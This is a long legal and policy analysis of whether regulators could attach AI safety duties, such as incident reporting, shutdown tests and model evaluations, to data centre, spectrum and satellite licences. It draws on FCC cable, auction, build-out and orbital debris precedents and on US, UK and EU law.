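The FCC stretched the statute further to regulate cable television. Cable systems picked up broadcasts and sent them to subscribers by wire, which made them neither broadcasters nor common carriers (companies, such as telephone networks, that must serve everyone on equal terms). In 1959 the FCC concluded that it had no general power over cable and asked Congress for a law. The Senate debated a bill and sent it back to committee. The FCC then began to regulate anyway, starting with the microwave relay companies that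 supplied distant signals to cable systems, because it already had power over those companies. By 1966 it had rules for all cable systems, including a ban on bringing distant stations into the 100 largest television markets without its approval. It asked Congress for a law again that year, again without success.

A San Diego television station complained that cable companies were bringing in Los Angeles channels and dividing its audience. In *United States v. Southwestern Cable Co.* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the FCC's power to intervene. Bills to grant that power had failed, but the Court thought this proved little, since Congress might have believed that the FCC already had the power. The Court allowed the FCC to regulate cable only as far as was "reasonably ancillary" to its duties over television broadcasting.

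Later cases show how uncertain that limit was. In 1972 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a rule requiring cable systems to produce some programmes, but only four justices relied on the 1968 test. In 1979 the Court struck down rules that gave outsiders access to cable channels, because the rules treated cable operators as common carriers and the 1934 Act forbade treating broadcasters that way. Cable companies had operated for about two decades under rules that rested on implied power when Congress passed a general cable law in 1984.

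The FCC succeeded where Hoover failed because its statute let it prescribe "restrictions and conditions", and because it had evidence that cable threatened something it was already responsible for. An AI safety obligation needs the same kind of statutory power and evidence. A grid regulator might show that a large training run could suddenly drop hundreds of megawatts of demand and destabilise the network. That evidence would justify a duty to report shutdowns, but not a duty to report that a model had deceived its users.

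### After *Loper Bright*

*Loper Bright*, the 2024 ruling that critics of the FCC's debris rules cite, ended the Chevron doctrine, under which judges had deferred to agencies since 1984. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) explains that judges may still find an agency's view of its powers persuasive, depending on how thorough, well reasoned and consistent over time it is. An agency that first claims in 2026 that a 1934 statute gives it power over AI will do badly on consistency. The FCC of the 1960s would also do badly, because it reversed its position on cable within seven years.

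*Southwestern Cable* is older than the Chevron doctrine, and *Loper Bright* did not overrule it. But the 1968 Court looked for "compelling evidence" that Congress had meant to withhold the power, while a judge today would look for evidence that Congress had granted it. The 1943 ruling is safer because *Loper Bright* still allows Congress to give an agency discretion expressly, and the "public interest" standard does that. The judge would then decide the limits of that discretion.

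The FCC lost a major case this way in January 2025, when the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit threw out its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. The Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) explains that the judges interpreted the 1934 Act for themselves and classed broadband as a lightly regulated "information service". Computing sold from a satellite would probably fall into the same class. The FCC would still license the satellite's radio, but it could not easily claim wide power over the service.

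A second doctrine applies when an agency claims broad power. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required "clear congressional authorization" before an agency could decide a question of major economic or political significance. The EPA could set emission standards for coal plants, but it could not use them to shift the country towards other sources of electricity. The Sixth Circuit did not need this doctrine to strike down the FCC's net neutrality rules, according to Davis Polk's *Sixth Circuit, applying Loper Bright, rejects FCC's net neutrality regulations*.

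Mark and Scher have "no doubt" that the doctrine would apply to a scheme for approving AI models, and conclude that no existing agency could run one without a new statute. They also doubt that such a scheme could rest on the Defense Production Act, which President Biden's 2023 order relied on, because Congress wrote the Act to secure supplies for national defence. A modest licence condition is less vulnerable to the doctrine. Requiring one site to report break-ins does not restructure an industry, although putting the same clause in every data centre permit might start to look like national AI policy.

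A reporting duty in a single licence also avoids a procedural delay. A federal agency that asks ten or more people the same questions normally needs approval from the White House budget office, which can take more than six months. Federal rules about public property, grants and contracts are also exempt from the usual public comment period, so agencies can set terms for a lease or purchase more quickly, but outsiders have less chance to object.

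### Bargaining over permits

The unconstitutional conditions doctrine limits what an authority can demand in return for a permit, even when it could refuse the permit outright. The limits are strictest when the authority demands property. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), the commission would let a family replace a beach house only if they let the public walk across their land. It argued that the new house would block the view of the sea from the road, but the Supreme Court found no connection between that view and a path along the beach. In *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994), the Court added that a demand must be roughly proportional to the harm the project would cause.

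*Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013) extended both tests to demands for money. A Florida landowner wanted to build on wetlands, and the district told him to shrink the project or pay to improve public land several miles away. He refused, and the district denied the permit. The Court held that the tests apply even when an authority denies a permit because the owner rejected its demand. In *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024), it held that the tests also cover demands that a legislature writes into general law.

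Suppose a county will permit a data centre only if the owner pays $5 million to a university for AI safety research. The county would have to show that the building creates the need for that research, and that $5 million is in proportion to that need. It could much more easily justify charging for the extra fire engines the site needs. The cases that set these two tests concern land use, and a duty to file a report takes neither land nor money, so the tests usually shouldn't apply to it.

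Requiring access for inspectors comes closer to a taking of property, but it can still be lawful. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that let union organisers enter farms, but said that an authority may normally make reasonable health and safety inspections a condition of a permit. Checking cooling systems or door locks fits that description, but reading a developer's training code might not.

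Conditions must also treat similar operators alike. Mark and Scher describe *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), in which an Illinois village refused to connect a woman's home to the water supply unless she gave it access to a 33-foot strip of her land, although it had asked her neighbours for 15 feet. The Supreme Court allowed her to claim unequal treatment without belonging to a protected group. An authority that puts a heavier AI duty on one data centre than on its neighbour should therefore record a reason, such as the site's size or a past breach.

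### A model evaluation condition in court

Mark, of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote their paper about laws that would require government approval before a company releases a model. They think such laws can survive if Congress passes them. Their reasoning is less encouraging for a licence condition.

A state energy agency that licenses large data centres might add a condition that the owner may not run a new model until an approved laboratory has shown that the model cannot usefully help someone make a biological weapon. The condition would fail at once because the agency's statute concerns electricity. If the state legislature amended the statute to cover AI, the dispute would then be about free speech.

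Mark and Scher argue that the First Amendment probably does not protect model weights, which are instructions to a machine, but probably does protect the algorithms that engineers write and discuss. It probably also protects a model's output as the user's speech. The condition stops that output until an official approves, so it is a licensing scheme for speech. Such a scheme must have clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and it must put the burden of justifying a refusal on the government. The energy agency could offer access to a court, but because it has no staff who understand the tests, it could not easily define "usefully help", decide quickly or prove that a model was dangerous.

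Regulations that do not depend on the content of speech face a lower standard and do not need these safeguards. Mark and Scher hope that many safety tests will qualify because they examine conduct, such as a model's attempts to gain power. That argument is weak for the biological weapons test, which examines the content of the model's answers. Mark and Scher accept that a court might treat such a test as a restriction on content. The government would then have to show that it has a compelling interest and that the rule covers neither much more nor much less speech than necessary.

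They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid training designated terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution, without proof that an attack was near. The case helps to show a compelling interest, but it gives less support to the claim that the rule fits that interest. The data centre condition would block a whole model, even for customers who never ask about biology, when a filter on dangerous answers might be enough. It would also leave the same model running at every other site. A court could therefore find that the condition restricts both too much and too little, and restricting too little is hard to avoid when a rule applies to one building.

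The agency could instead drop the approval requirement and require the owner to keep a copy of the developer's test report. This removes the restraint on speech but compels someone to speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably could not force social media companies to report how they define and police categories such as hate speech. A duty to report the time and cause of a break-in is legally safer because it covers facts rather than opinions on a disputed subject.

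Fair procedure matters if the agency later wants to withdraw the licence. Mark and Scher cite *Bell v. Burson* (1971), in which Georgia suspended the licences of uninsured drivers after accidents without first considering whether they might be at fault. The Supreme Court required a hearing before the suspension. In an emergency, courts allow officials to act before a hearing, for example to seize spoiled food. Mark and Scher advise against licences of indefinite length, because a company whose licence ends on a fixed date has a weaker claim to keep it.

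### Federal pressure on state conditions

A valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, but as of late November 2026 Congress had passed no law pre-empting state AI rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main attempts at pre-emption in the past year as an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement. Alan Butler, director of the privacy group EPIC, argues that the President has no authority to "eliminate" state laws.

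The White House order of December 2025 directs the Attorney General to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. States with "onerous" AI laws are to lose some federal broadband funds, and agencies may offer other grants on condition that a state agrees not to enforce such laws. The order's exceptions for data centre infrastructure and state procurement apply only to the advisers' proposal, so they neither stop the task force from suing over a data centre condition nor bind Congress.

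The order also tells the FCC's chairman to open a proceeding on a federal reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The FCC would need a statute for that, as it would to put an AI duty in a satellite licence. Net neutrality is a discouraging precedent. *Loper Bright Delivers Another Death Blow to Net Neutrality* points out that California's own net neutrality law stayed in force when the FCC lost its power over broadband providers. The Federal Trade Commission has the same difficulty. In July it proposed a statement that laws like Colorado's AI Act are "impliedly preempted" where they conflict with a federal scheme, and EPIC replied that the agency has no power to pre-empt state law.

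Legal pressure can lead a state to change a law without a court ruling. After Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's Act, the state replaced it in May 2026 with a law based on notices, before any court had decided the case. EPIC says the new version drops "many important safety and testing requirements". A state agency with a small legal budget might give up a licence condition in the same way.

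The FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast. States would keep their procurement rules, their generally applicable laws and their rules for companies that deploy AI. A state could therefore still make the owner of a data centre report incidents, if courts did not treat the owner as a developer. The part of the clause that makes customers notify the owner is more likely to be barred, since some of those customers are developers. In November Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, proposed "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. That would remove most of the problem, although someone would have to decide which state laws are more protective.

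A state has more freedom to set conditions as a buyer or landowner than as a regulator. In the *Boston Harbor* case of 1993, the Supreme Court let a Massachusetts agency require a labour agreement on its own construction project, although federal law prevented the state from regulating labour relations in that way. This freedom covers the state's own project but not the supplier's general conduct. In 1986 the Court had stopped Wisconsin from refusing to buy from companies that repeatedly broke federal labour law, because the state was punishing the companies rather than choosing a better product. By the same reasoning, a state could require incident reports about an AI system it buys or a data centre on land it leases out. Its legal case would be weaker if it refused to buy from any developer that lacked a safety policy it approved of.

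Alaska required buyers of state timber to process the logs in Alaska before exporting them. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down this requirement in 1984, and four justices reasoned that a state's freedom to set terms as a trader ends with the sale. A lease gives the state a continuing interest in its land, which makes a lasting condition easier to defend.

A state utility commission is a regulator, so it cannot rely on these cases, and its reasons for imposing a condition matter a great deal. In 1983 the Court upheld a California law that stopped new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste. Federal law reserved nuclear safety for the federal government, but the Court accepted that California was worried about cost. If Congress reserves AI safety for a federal body, a commission could still require large data centres to report sudden changes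 in their electricity demand if its purpose was to protect the grid. The commission would undermine its case by writing in the order that its real aim was to watch AI developers. A city also needs to check whether its state forbids it to regulate AI through planning permits.

### The United Kingdom and the European Union

British authorities can attach a condition only if a statute gives them the power, and they must use that power for the statute's purpose. British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so a clear Act settles most disputes. A planning condition must serve a planning purpose and relate fairly to the development. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can set the terms of a radio licence under the Wireless Telegraphy Act 2006 if they are objectively justified, proportionate, transparent and not unduly discriminatory. An AI reporting duty in a radio licence would be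 easier to defend if it protected spectrum or network security.

EU law gives national telecom regulators less discretion. The European Electronic Communications Code of 2018 lists the conditions they may attach to spectrum rights and allows no others. The list includes network security but not the safety of AI models. The AI Act also prevents member states from restricting the development or use of AI systems in matters it covers, unless the Act expressly allows it. A national regulator that wanted to require a model evaluation in a spectrum licence would therefore need European law to change first. A government buyer could still set requirements for a system it was buying, within EU procurement rules.

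## Conditions in spectrum licences

A regulator with the legal power to attach a condition to a spectrum licence must choose whether to do so in the rules of an auction, when the licence passes to a new holder, or at renewal. In an auction, every bidder sees the same terms in advance. A bidder that dislikes a duty can offer less or stay away, so the regulator may get a lower price or fail to sell the licence.

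When a company wants to sell its spectrum licence, the buyer and seller need the regulator's consent, which gives them a reason to offer concessions. The FCC's *Applications of Spectrum Business Trust 2025-1, Space Exploration Technologies Corp., and EchoStar* (2026), an order that let SpaceX buy frequencies from the satellite and mobile company EchoStar, sets out the American rules. The FCC must judge the buyer as if it had applied for the licence itself. The companies must prove that the deal benefits the public, and the FCC can turn the benefits they claim into conditions. If the FCC cannot find that the deal serves the public, it must send the application to a hearing, and the delay alone could ruin a large deal. However, the conditions apply only to the buyer, so its competitors may never face them.

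By the time a licence comes up for renewal, the holder has usually built a network that would be expensive to move to other frequencies. It has more to lose than a bidder, but refusing renewal would also cut off its customers. Renewal is therefore a good time to add modest duties that a holder would rather accept than fight. Regulators also gain leverage when a holder is about to miss a deadline and has to ask for more time.

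### The C and D Blocks

In January 2008 the FCC began auctioning the 700 MHz band. It divided the frequencies into five blocks and attached unusual duties to two. Companies that won C Block licences had to let customers use the devices and applications of their choice, and could not lock phones to their own networks. The winner of the D Block would have to build a national broadband network and share it with the emergency services.

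The FCC also set a reserve price, the lowest total it would accept, for each block. The FCC's *Auction 73* (2007) lists the reserves and the D Block's minimum opening bid.

| | C Block | D Block |
|---|---|---|
| Spectrum | 22 MHz | 10 MHz |
| Licences | 12 regional | 1 national |
| Special duty | Open access for devices and applications | Shared public safety network |
| Reserve price | $4,637,854,000 | $1,330,000,000 |
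| Reserve per MHz | $211 million | $133 million |
| Highest bid | $4.713 billion by round 17 | $472,042,000 |

Bids for the C Block passed the reserve price in round 17. If they had not, the FCC would have auctioned the block again without the open-access duty, according to Urgent Communications' *High bids for 700 MHz break key thresholds*. Companies that wanted open networks therefore had a reason to push the price up. Next TV's *Spectrum Auction Update* named Google as a likely bidder for that reason, even if it did not want the licences.

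Fierce Network reported that the D Block received its only bid in the first round. The bid matched the minimum opening bid and was 35% of the reserve. Nobody raised it before the auction closed after 260 rounds, according to Urgent Communications' *700 MHz auction concludes with just one D Block bid*. The FCC rejected the bid but still raised $19.1 billion from the other blocks, so the bidders did not lack money.

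The comparison suggests that bidders will accept a light duty and refuse a heavy one, but the blocks also differed in other ways. The D Block was smaller and came as a single national licence, which few companies could afford to build on. Frontline Wireless, a start-up that had promised to win it, withdrew shortly before the auction, according to RCR Wireless News' *Auction activity slows*. The D Block attracted only one bid, even though the FCC had set a much lower reserve price per megahertz for it.

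Uncertainty may have mattered as much as cost. C Block bidders could read the terms of their obligation before the auction and estimate the lost revenue. D Block bidders had to name a price before they knew what the emergency services would ask for, because the winner was expected to negotiate a network-sharing agreement after the auction.

### Verizon's open-access duty

Verizon won nine of the 12 C Block licences and launched its 4G service on them in December 2010. Four months later it asked an app store to hide 11 tethering applications from its customers, and the store complied. The applications let customers connect a laptop to the internet through a phone without paying Verizon's monthly tethering fee. The campaign group Free Press (2012) complained that Verizon had violated its licence conditions, and the FCC opened an investigation.

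Verizon Wireless settled in July 2012. Under the FCC's *Cellco Partnership d/b/a Verizon Wireless* (2012), it had to appoint a compliance officer, train staff every year, have lawyers check its requests to app stores, and report any further breach within 15 days. These duties expired after two years, but the licence condition continued. According to the Benton Institute's *Verizon Wireless To Pay $1.25 Million To Settle Investigation*, Verizon also paid $1.25 million. This was about 0.03% of the C Block's reserve price. Community Networks' *Verizon Wireless Busted for Violating Network Neutrality* reports that Verizon called the payment a "voluntary contribution" and did not admit a breach.

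The open-access duty was therefore enforceable in law, but Verizon could easily afford the settlement. It is unclear how much the settlement changed Verizon's conduct. Techdirt's *Verizon Wireless 'Settles' With FCC For Blocking Tethering Apps* argued that the company was already moving away from blocking these applications. The case also depended on customers being able to notice that an application had disappeared, whereas few people outside a data centre would notice that its owner had failed to report an AI incident.

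The condition on Verizon's licences also gave the FCC a reason to ask less of the whole mobile industry. In December 2010 the FCC adopted weaker open-internet rules for mobile networks than for fixed ones. Eggerton reported in *Verizon Wireless Settles FCC App-Blocking Investigation* that, according to Commissioner Mignon Clyburn, one reason was the expectation that Verizon would follow its C Block conditions.

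### How the ban on locked phones fell away

The ban on locked phones lasted longer. In 2019 Verizon asked the FCC to declare that the ban had always allowed a temporary lock. The FCC's *Service Rules for the 698-746, 747-762 and 777-792 MHz Bands* (2019) rejected that reading but granted a partial waiver that let Verizon lock each phone for 60 days. Verizon had reported losing almost 210,000 phones and about $190 million to fraud in 2018. Some of these losses were to thieves who obtained phones under stolen identities and resold them. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, supported the waiver. T-Mobile objected that the waiver would "eviscerate" the rule, and the FCC replied that the rule would apply as before after the 60 days.

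Seven years later, the FCC's *Service Rules for the 698-746, 747-762 and 777-792 MHz Bands* (2026) waived the 60-day limit too. The waiver, issued in January, covers Verizon's own customers and those of TracFone, a prepaid phone company to which Verizon had extended the limit in a 2021 merger. Verizon now follows a voluntary industry code, under which it unlocks a phone on a monthly contract once the customer has paid for it, and a prepaid phone within a year.

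Verizon's evidence was mixed. It estimated that it lost 784,703 phones to fraud in 2023, more than three times the 2018 figure, even though it could lock phones for 60 days by then. The FCC concluded that 60 days was too short. The increase could also mean that locks do little, but the two years are hard to compare because TracFone had brought in about 20 million prepaid customers. TracFone's records are more useful. After it cut its lock from one year to 60 days, the number of iPhones that customers disconnected after two payments or fewer rose by 55%. Public Knowledge, which opposed this second waiver, pointed out that AT&T and T-Mobile lock phones for longer and also report a lot of fraud.

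When the FCC waived this duty eighteen years after the auction, it gave particular weight to the fact that Verizon was the only national carrier bound by it. Verizon had known when it bid that the duty came with the C Block and not with the other blocks. If bidders lowered their offers in 2008 to allow for the duty, the public had already paid for a benefit that the waiver removed.

The waiver lasts until the FCC decides on an approach for the whole industry, which it first proposed in 2024. Law360's *GOP Sens. Back FCC Cellphone 'Unlocking' Rules* reports that Republican senators support a uniform standard. Such a standard would make the C Block duty part of general law, though it might let carriers keep phones locked for longer.

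A licence condition can pass to other companies through private contracts, and a waiver for the licence holder does not automatically release them. Appalachian Wireless, a small operator in Kentucky, leases C Block spectrum from Verizon, and its lease requires it to follow the open-access rules. In February 2026 it asked for the same waiver as Verizon, according to an FCC notice (2026).

### From the D Block to FirstNet

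In 2012 Congress created FirstNet, a federal authority responsible for the national public safety broadband network that the D Block had been meant to support. The law provided a governance structure, money from spectrum auctions and additional frequencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Spectrum Policy in the Age of Broadband*. Those frequencies included the D Block. The following year the FCC (2013) dismissed the remaining petitions about the planned partnership with a private licensee because they no longer mattered.

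The D Block duty never bound a company, because nobody won the licence. Congress wrote the duty's purpose into law within four years, but did not do the same for the C Block's open-access duty. FirstNet also has stronger legal protection, because the FCC can waive its own rules but not an Act of Congress.

### Whether build-out duties work

A build-out duty requires a licence holder to serve a certain share of people or territory by a fixed date. It stops companies from buying frequencies and leaving them idle. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined these duties in *Spectrum Management* (2014). It chose five of about 45 types of wireless service and checked the records of 26,217 licences with deadlines up to the end of 2012.

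Holders met the duty for 75% of these licences, and the FCC terminated 14%. Most of the rest either never reached their deadline or kept only some of their frequencies. Compliance varied widely between services. It was 96% for the radio licences that companies use for their own operations, such as dispatching vehicles, but only 19% for licences in the 220 MHz band, where suitable equipment was scarce.

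The FCC granted 74% of the 3,099 requests for more time. Its officials explained that companies usually ask informally first and drop weak requests. Some people GAO interviewed worried that so many extensions would make the deadlines look optional.

These figures show that the FCC enforced its rules and that most holders complied, according to their own certifications. They do not show that the duties increased coverage, because a mobile company that wants customers might have built the same network without a deadline. Measuring the duties' effect would require comparing similar areas or companies under stricter and looser duties, which GAO did not attempt. The 28 companies, industry groups and experts it interviewed generally thought that the duties sped up service and discouraged hoarding, but they disagreed about whether the duties helped rural areas.

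### EchoStar's missed chance to become a national carrier

Dish Network, a large licence holder with a troubled business, tested these duties harder than any licence in the GAO sample. Dish, a satellite television company that EchoStar later acquired, made build-out commitments as part of T-Mobile's merger with its rival Sprint, which the FCC approved in 2019. Mobile licence holders can normally choose which service to offer, but Dish gave up that choice for some of its licences and agreed to build and offer 5G broadband.

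The ordinary rules already required service to 70% or 75% of the population in each licence area, depending on the band. A holder that misses the final deadline automatically loses the licence for that area and cannot regain it. In September 2024 EchoStar asked for more time on certain licences and, in exchange, offered "accelerated and expanded" coverage on others by the end of that year.

By mid-2025 the FCC was reviewing EchoStar's use of its spectrum, and the company had missed interest payments on its debt. The Wall Street Journal reported that EchoStar was preparing for a possible bankruptcy. That could have made the licences harder to recover, as the FCC had learned in the NextWave case. In August EchoStar announced a spectrum sale and described it as a step towards resolving the FCC's inquiries. In September it agreed to sell frequencies to SpaceX, and an amendment in November brought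 the total to about 65 MHz. The FCC later described the SpaceX sale as a $17 billion transaction.

The threat of losing the licences probably helped move the frequencies to a company that wanted to use them. But EchoStar received the sale price for spectrum that the FCC described as underused. A build-out duty is a weak deterrent if the holder can sell before the regulator takes the licence back.

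To meet the duty, EchoStar had hired builders and rented space on towers and rooftops across the country. SpaceX will not use that network. Contractors and landlords told the FCC that EchoStar no longer intended to pay them for work its licence conditions had required. EchoStar disputed their claims and said it had settled with hundreds of suppliers.

The FCC made EchoStar put $2.4 billion into a trust as a condition of its spectrum sales to SpaceX and AT&T. Suppliers can claim from the trust once they have a court judgment, an arbitration award or a settlement. An AI safety condition could also create businesses that depend on it, such as the outside auditors an operator hires to comply. Whoever drafts the condition should decide who pays them if it ends early.

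### SpaceX's new milestones

SpaceX wants the frequencies for a service that connects satellites directly to ordinary phones, and has applied to launch up to 15,000 satellites for it. In May 2026 the FCC waived the requirement to build a ground network, because a satellite beam and a phone mast cannot use the same frequency in the same place without severe interference. The FCC replaced the requirement with targets SpaceX had proposed in a letter, which the order reprints as an appendix.

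| Deadline | Signal quality | Upload speed per MHz | Data per MHz in each beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2029 | 5 dB for 70% of the time | 100 kbps | 300 kbps down, 100 kbps up |
| November 2031 | 5 dB for 80% of the time | 200 kbps | No new target |
| November 2036 | 10 dB for 90% of the time | 300 kbps | 600 kbps down, 200 kbps up |

The first two measures apply outdoors across 90% of each licence area. A signal quality of 5 dB means the signal is about three times as strong as the interference and noise, and 10 dB means it is ten times as strong. At least 95% of users must get the upload speed in the table. On a 10 MHz block, that is one megabit per second in 2029 and three in 2036.

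SpaceX must submit its measurement plan for the FCC's approval at least nine months before the first deadline. It must then certify its results within 30 days of each deadline and send measurements within six months. This process is stricter than the self-certification that GAO described. An AI duty could also require operators to submit their test methods for approval well before the results are due.

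The early penalties are mild. If SpaceX misses the 2029 targets for a licence, its final deadline for that licence comes one year earlier. Missing the 2031 targets brings the deadline forward by two more years, to November 2033 in the worst case. If SpaceX misses the final targets for a licence area, it loses that licence. But a company that has missed earlier targets may miss the final ones too, and by then the FCC would have to decide whether to cut off phone users who depend on the service.

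The wording is also ambiguous. The early penalties apply if SpaceX "has failed to meet all of" the targets. The FCC probably means that missing any one target is a failure, but SpaceX could argue that the penalties apply only if it misses every one. "Fails to meet any one of the targets" would avoid the dispute.

The FCC granted the waiver over objections from two opponents. The Rural Wireless Association argued that the FCC should change its general rules instead of waiving them for one company. Liberty Latin America, which operates in Puerto Rico, pointed out that in 2024 the FCC had refused to count satellite coverage towards terrestrial build-out duties. The FCC answered that the earlier decision did not prevent a waiver. SpaceX submitted its final commitments on the day the FCC adopted the order, four months after the formal comment period had closed. Critics therefore had no real chance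 to challenge the numbers.

SpaceX's new duties are legally enforceable, but nobody can know until 2029 whether it will comply. The duties may also influence later law, because the FCC plans to keep assessing which build-out rules suit satellite phone services in general.

### An AI duty in a spectrum licence

Suppose the FCC auctions frequencies for orbital data centres and requires the winner to report any incident in which software takes control of a satellite's transmitters. That duty clearly relates to radio. If reports, logs and an annual drill cost $5 million a year over a 15-year licence, a bidder that discounts future costs at 7% a year would lower its offer by about $46 million. That reduction should not prevent the sale of a licence worth $1 billion.

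A bidder that expected a waiver after five years would lower its offer by only about $21 million. If the waiver came as a surprise, the company would keep the other $25 million, and the public would have paid for ten years of reports it never received. A regulator that grants such a waiver could ask for that money back.

Bidders would be more likely to refuse a duty if they cannot estimate its cost, such as an obligation to host whatever safety tests a future AI regulator orders. Bidders for the D Block faced a similar risk. The drafter could limit this risk by listing the tests or capping their annual cost. If the work is too expensive for any bidder, Congress may have to pay for it, as it did for FirstNet.

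The C Block's fallback, a second auction without the licence condition, would be dangerous for an incident-reporting duty. Google had a commercial reason to want open networks, but few companies would gain from a competitor's incident reports. If there were only two or three serious bidders, they might all hold back and wait for the second auction. The regulator could instead keep the duty in the second auction and lower the reserve price.

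A later commission could waive almost any condition that rests on the FCC's own rules. It need not even hold a vote, since bureau chiefs signed both the phone-locking waivers and the SpaceX order. They had to find special circumstances and a public benefit, and a duty that applies to one company makes special circumstances easier to show. The first orbital data centre with an AI duty would be in Verizon's position. Applying the duty to every licence in the band would weaken that argument, and the condition could also limit waivers in advance:

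> A waiver of this condition shall last no longer than 12 months. An applicant for a waiver shall publish its evidence and propose another duty that would give the Authority the same information.

A later commission could waive this clause too, but it would have to explain why it no longer wanted the information.

The sale of a licence may be a better opportunity to add AI safety obligations than an auction. SpaceX acquired the AI company xAI in February 2026, three months before the FCC approved SpaceX's purchase of licences from EchoStar. With $17 billion at stake, SpaceX might have agreed to report AI incidents that affected its satellites if FCC staff had asked. The FCC could have made that promise a condition, as it did with the build-out targets, but would still have needed a basis in the Communications Act to enforce it.

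## Conditions in satellite licences, from debris to orbital data centres

The FCC has also used radio licences to control what companies do with satellites that have stopped working. No American agency directs traffic in orbit. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses launches and re-entries, but not what a satellite does in between, and the FCC's statute covers only communications. But almost every commercial satellite needs a radio, so the FCC could write duties about orbital debris into radio licences without waiting for Congress. An AI safety duty in a licence would start from a similar position today, with no specialist AI regulator and a licensing statute that covers a different subject.

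### How the debris duty grew

Satellites in low orbit travel at more than seven kilometres per second, and a collision between two can create thousands of fragments that threaten other satellites. In 2000 the FCC began asking applicants for one group of mobile-satellite frequencies how they would limit debris. It handled most other applications case by case until 2004, when it adopted a general rule.

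The 2004 rule mainly required disclosure. Each applicant had to file a plan for avoiding collisions, releasing stored energy such as leftover fuel, and disposing of the satellite at the end of its life. Once the FCC granted the licence, the operator had to follow its plan. FCC staff therefore did not need to design a disposal method for every kind of satellite, a task they were not qualified for.

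In 2020 the FCC added numerical requirements for satellite licences. An applicant had to show that each satellite had less than a one in 1,000 chance of hitting a large object, less than a one in 10,000 chance of causing a casualty on the ground, and at least a 90% chance of successful disposal, with a goal of 99% for large fleets. Because these requirements apply to each satellite separately, the total harm they allow grows with the fleet. At a 99% disposal rate, a fleet of 100 satellites leaves one dead satellite in orbit, while a fleet of a million leaves 10,000. An AI duty that applies separately to each data centre could have the same weakness.

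Eight companies asked the FCC to reconsider parts of the 2020 rules, according to New Space Economy's *Order on Reconsideration Related to the FCC's 2020 Orbital Debris Mitigation Order*. Six of them, including Boeing and EchoStar, filed together and objected to disclosure requirements on matters such as manoeuvrability and disposal reliability in large systems. The FCC answered the petitions in 2024.

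By then the FCC had also adopted its strictest debris rule. International guidelines let operators leave a satellite in low orbit for up to 25 years after its mission. In September 2022 the FCC cut the limit to five years for satellites that end their missions below 2,000 km, and gave operators two years to prepare. All four commissioners voted for the rule, although leaders of the House Science Committee from both parties had questioned the FCC's authority a few days earlier.

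The FCC bases these rules on the phrase "the larger and more effective use of radio", which the Supreme Court relied on in 1943, reasoning that debris can destroy radio satellites. The House committee's current leaders reject that argument. Even if a court accepted it, it would support some debris duties better than others. Removing dead satellites protects working ones, but the limit on casualties from falling debris has almost nothing to do with radio.

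### What two breaches cost

Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, wanted to launch four satellites, each 10 cm square and less than 3 cm thick. In December 2017 the FCC refused permission because tracking systems might not reliably detect objects that small. Swarm launched the satellites anyway the following month, on an Indian rocket.

In a December 2018 settlement, Swarm admitted the breach, paid $900,000 and agreed to notify the FCC before future launches. The FCC later licensed Swarm to operate 150 satellites, and SpaceX bought the company in 2021. The FCC could not stop the Indian launch, but Swarm had to settle because it needed more licences to build a business. A company that needed only one permission would have had less reason to cooperate.

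The first penalty for breaking a debris plan came in October 2023, 19 years after the general rule. Dish had promised in 2012 to retire its EchoStar-7 television satellite 300 km above the geostationary arc, the band about 36,000 km above the equator where many communications satellites operate. In February 2022, three months before the planned move, Dish found that the satellite had very little fuel left, and it reached only 122 km above the arc.

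Dish admitted liability and paid $150,000, less than 0.001% of its 2022 revenue of $16.7 billion. Nobody could repair the breach, because the satellite didn't have the fuel to go higher. The FCC might have prevented the breach by requiring annual fuel estimates and ordering the satellite's retirement when its fuel fell to a set reserve. A duty to shut down an AI system has the same problem if the operator first tests the off-switch in an emergency.

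A single debris penalty in 19 years could mean that most operators kept their promises or that the FCC rarely checked. Finding out which would require a count of how many satellites each operator retired as planned.

### Starlink's second generation

The FCC collected better evidence from SpaceX's second generation of Starlink internet satellites (Gen2). SpaceX asked to launch almost 30,000. In December 2022 the FCC allowed 7,500, postponed a decision on the rest, and required SpaceX to report twice a year on close approaches and failed satellites.

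The licence also limited the failed satellites SpaceX could leave in orbit to 100 object-years, where one object-year is one failed satellite staying in orbit for one year. Twenty failed satellites would reach that limit in five years. If SpaceX reached it, the company had to stop launching until the FCC approved a licence change that dealt with the cause. The FCC did not need to prove that SpaceX had been careless. A data centre's licence could similarly count failed shutdown tests and bar the owner from installing more AI chips once the count reaches a limit.

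SpaceX appears to have kept well within its limit. Particle News' *FCC authorizes 7500 more Starlink Gen2 satellites bringing total to 15000* reports two disposal failures in the first year. SpaceX later reported retiring 260 Starlink satellites in six months, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Controlled-Deorbit Report Discloses Decommissioning of 260 Starlink Satellites Over Six Months* (2026), but that figure doesn't show how many failed before SpaceX could remove them. Both figures come from SpaceX's own reports, although ground radar can show whether a satellite is still in orbit.

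In January 2026 the FCC allowed SpaceX another 7,500 Gen2 satellites and again deferred a decision on the rest. It also let SpaceX lower existing satellites to between 475 and 485 km, where air resistance removes dead ones sooner. isstracker.pl's *FCC approves 7,500 additional Starlink satellites* quotes the FCC as writing that it had "evaluated the real-world performance" of the earlier satellites.

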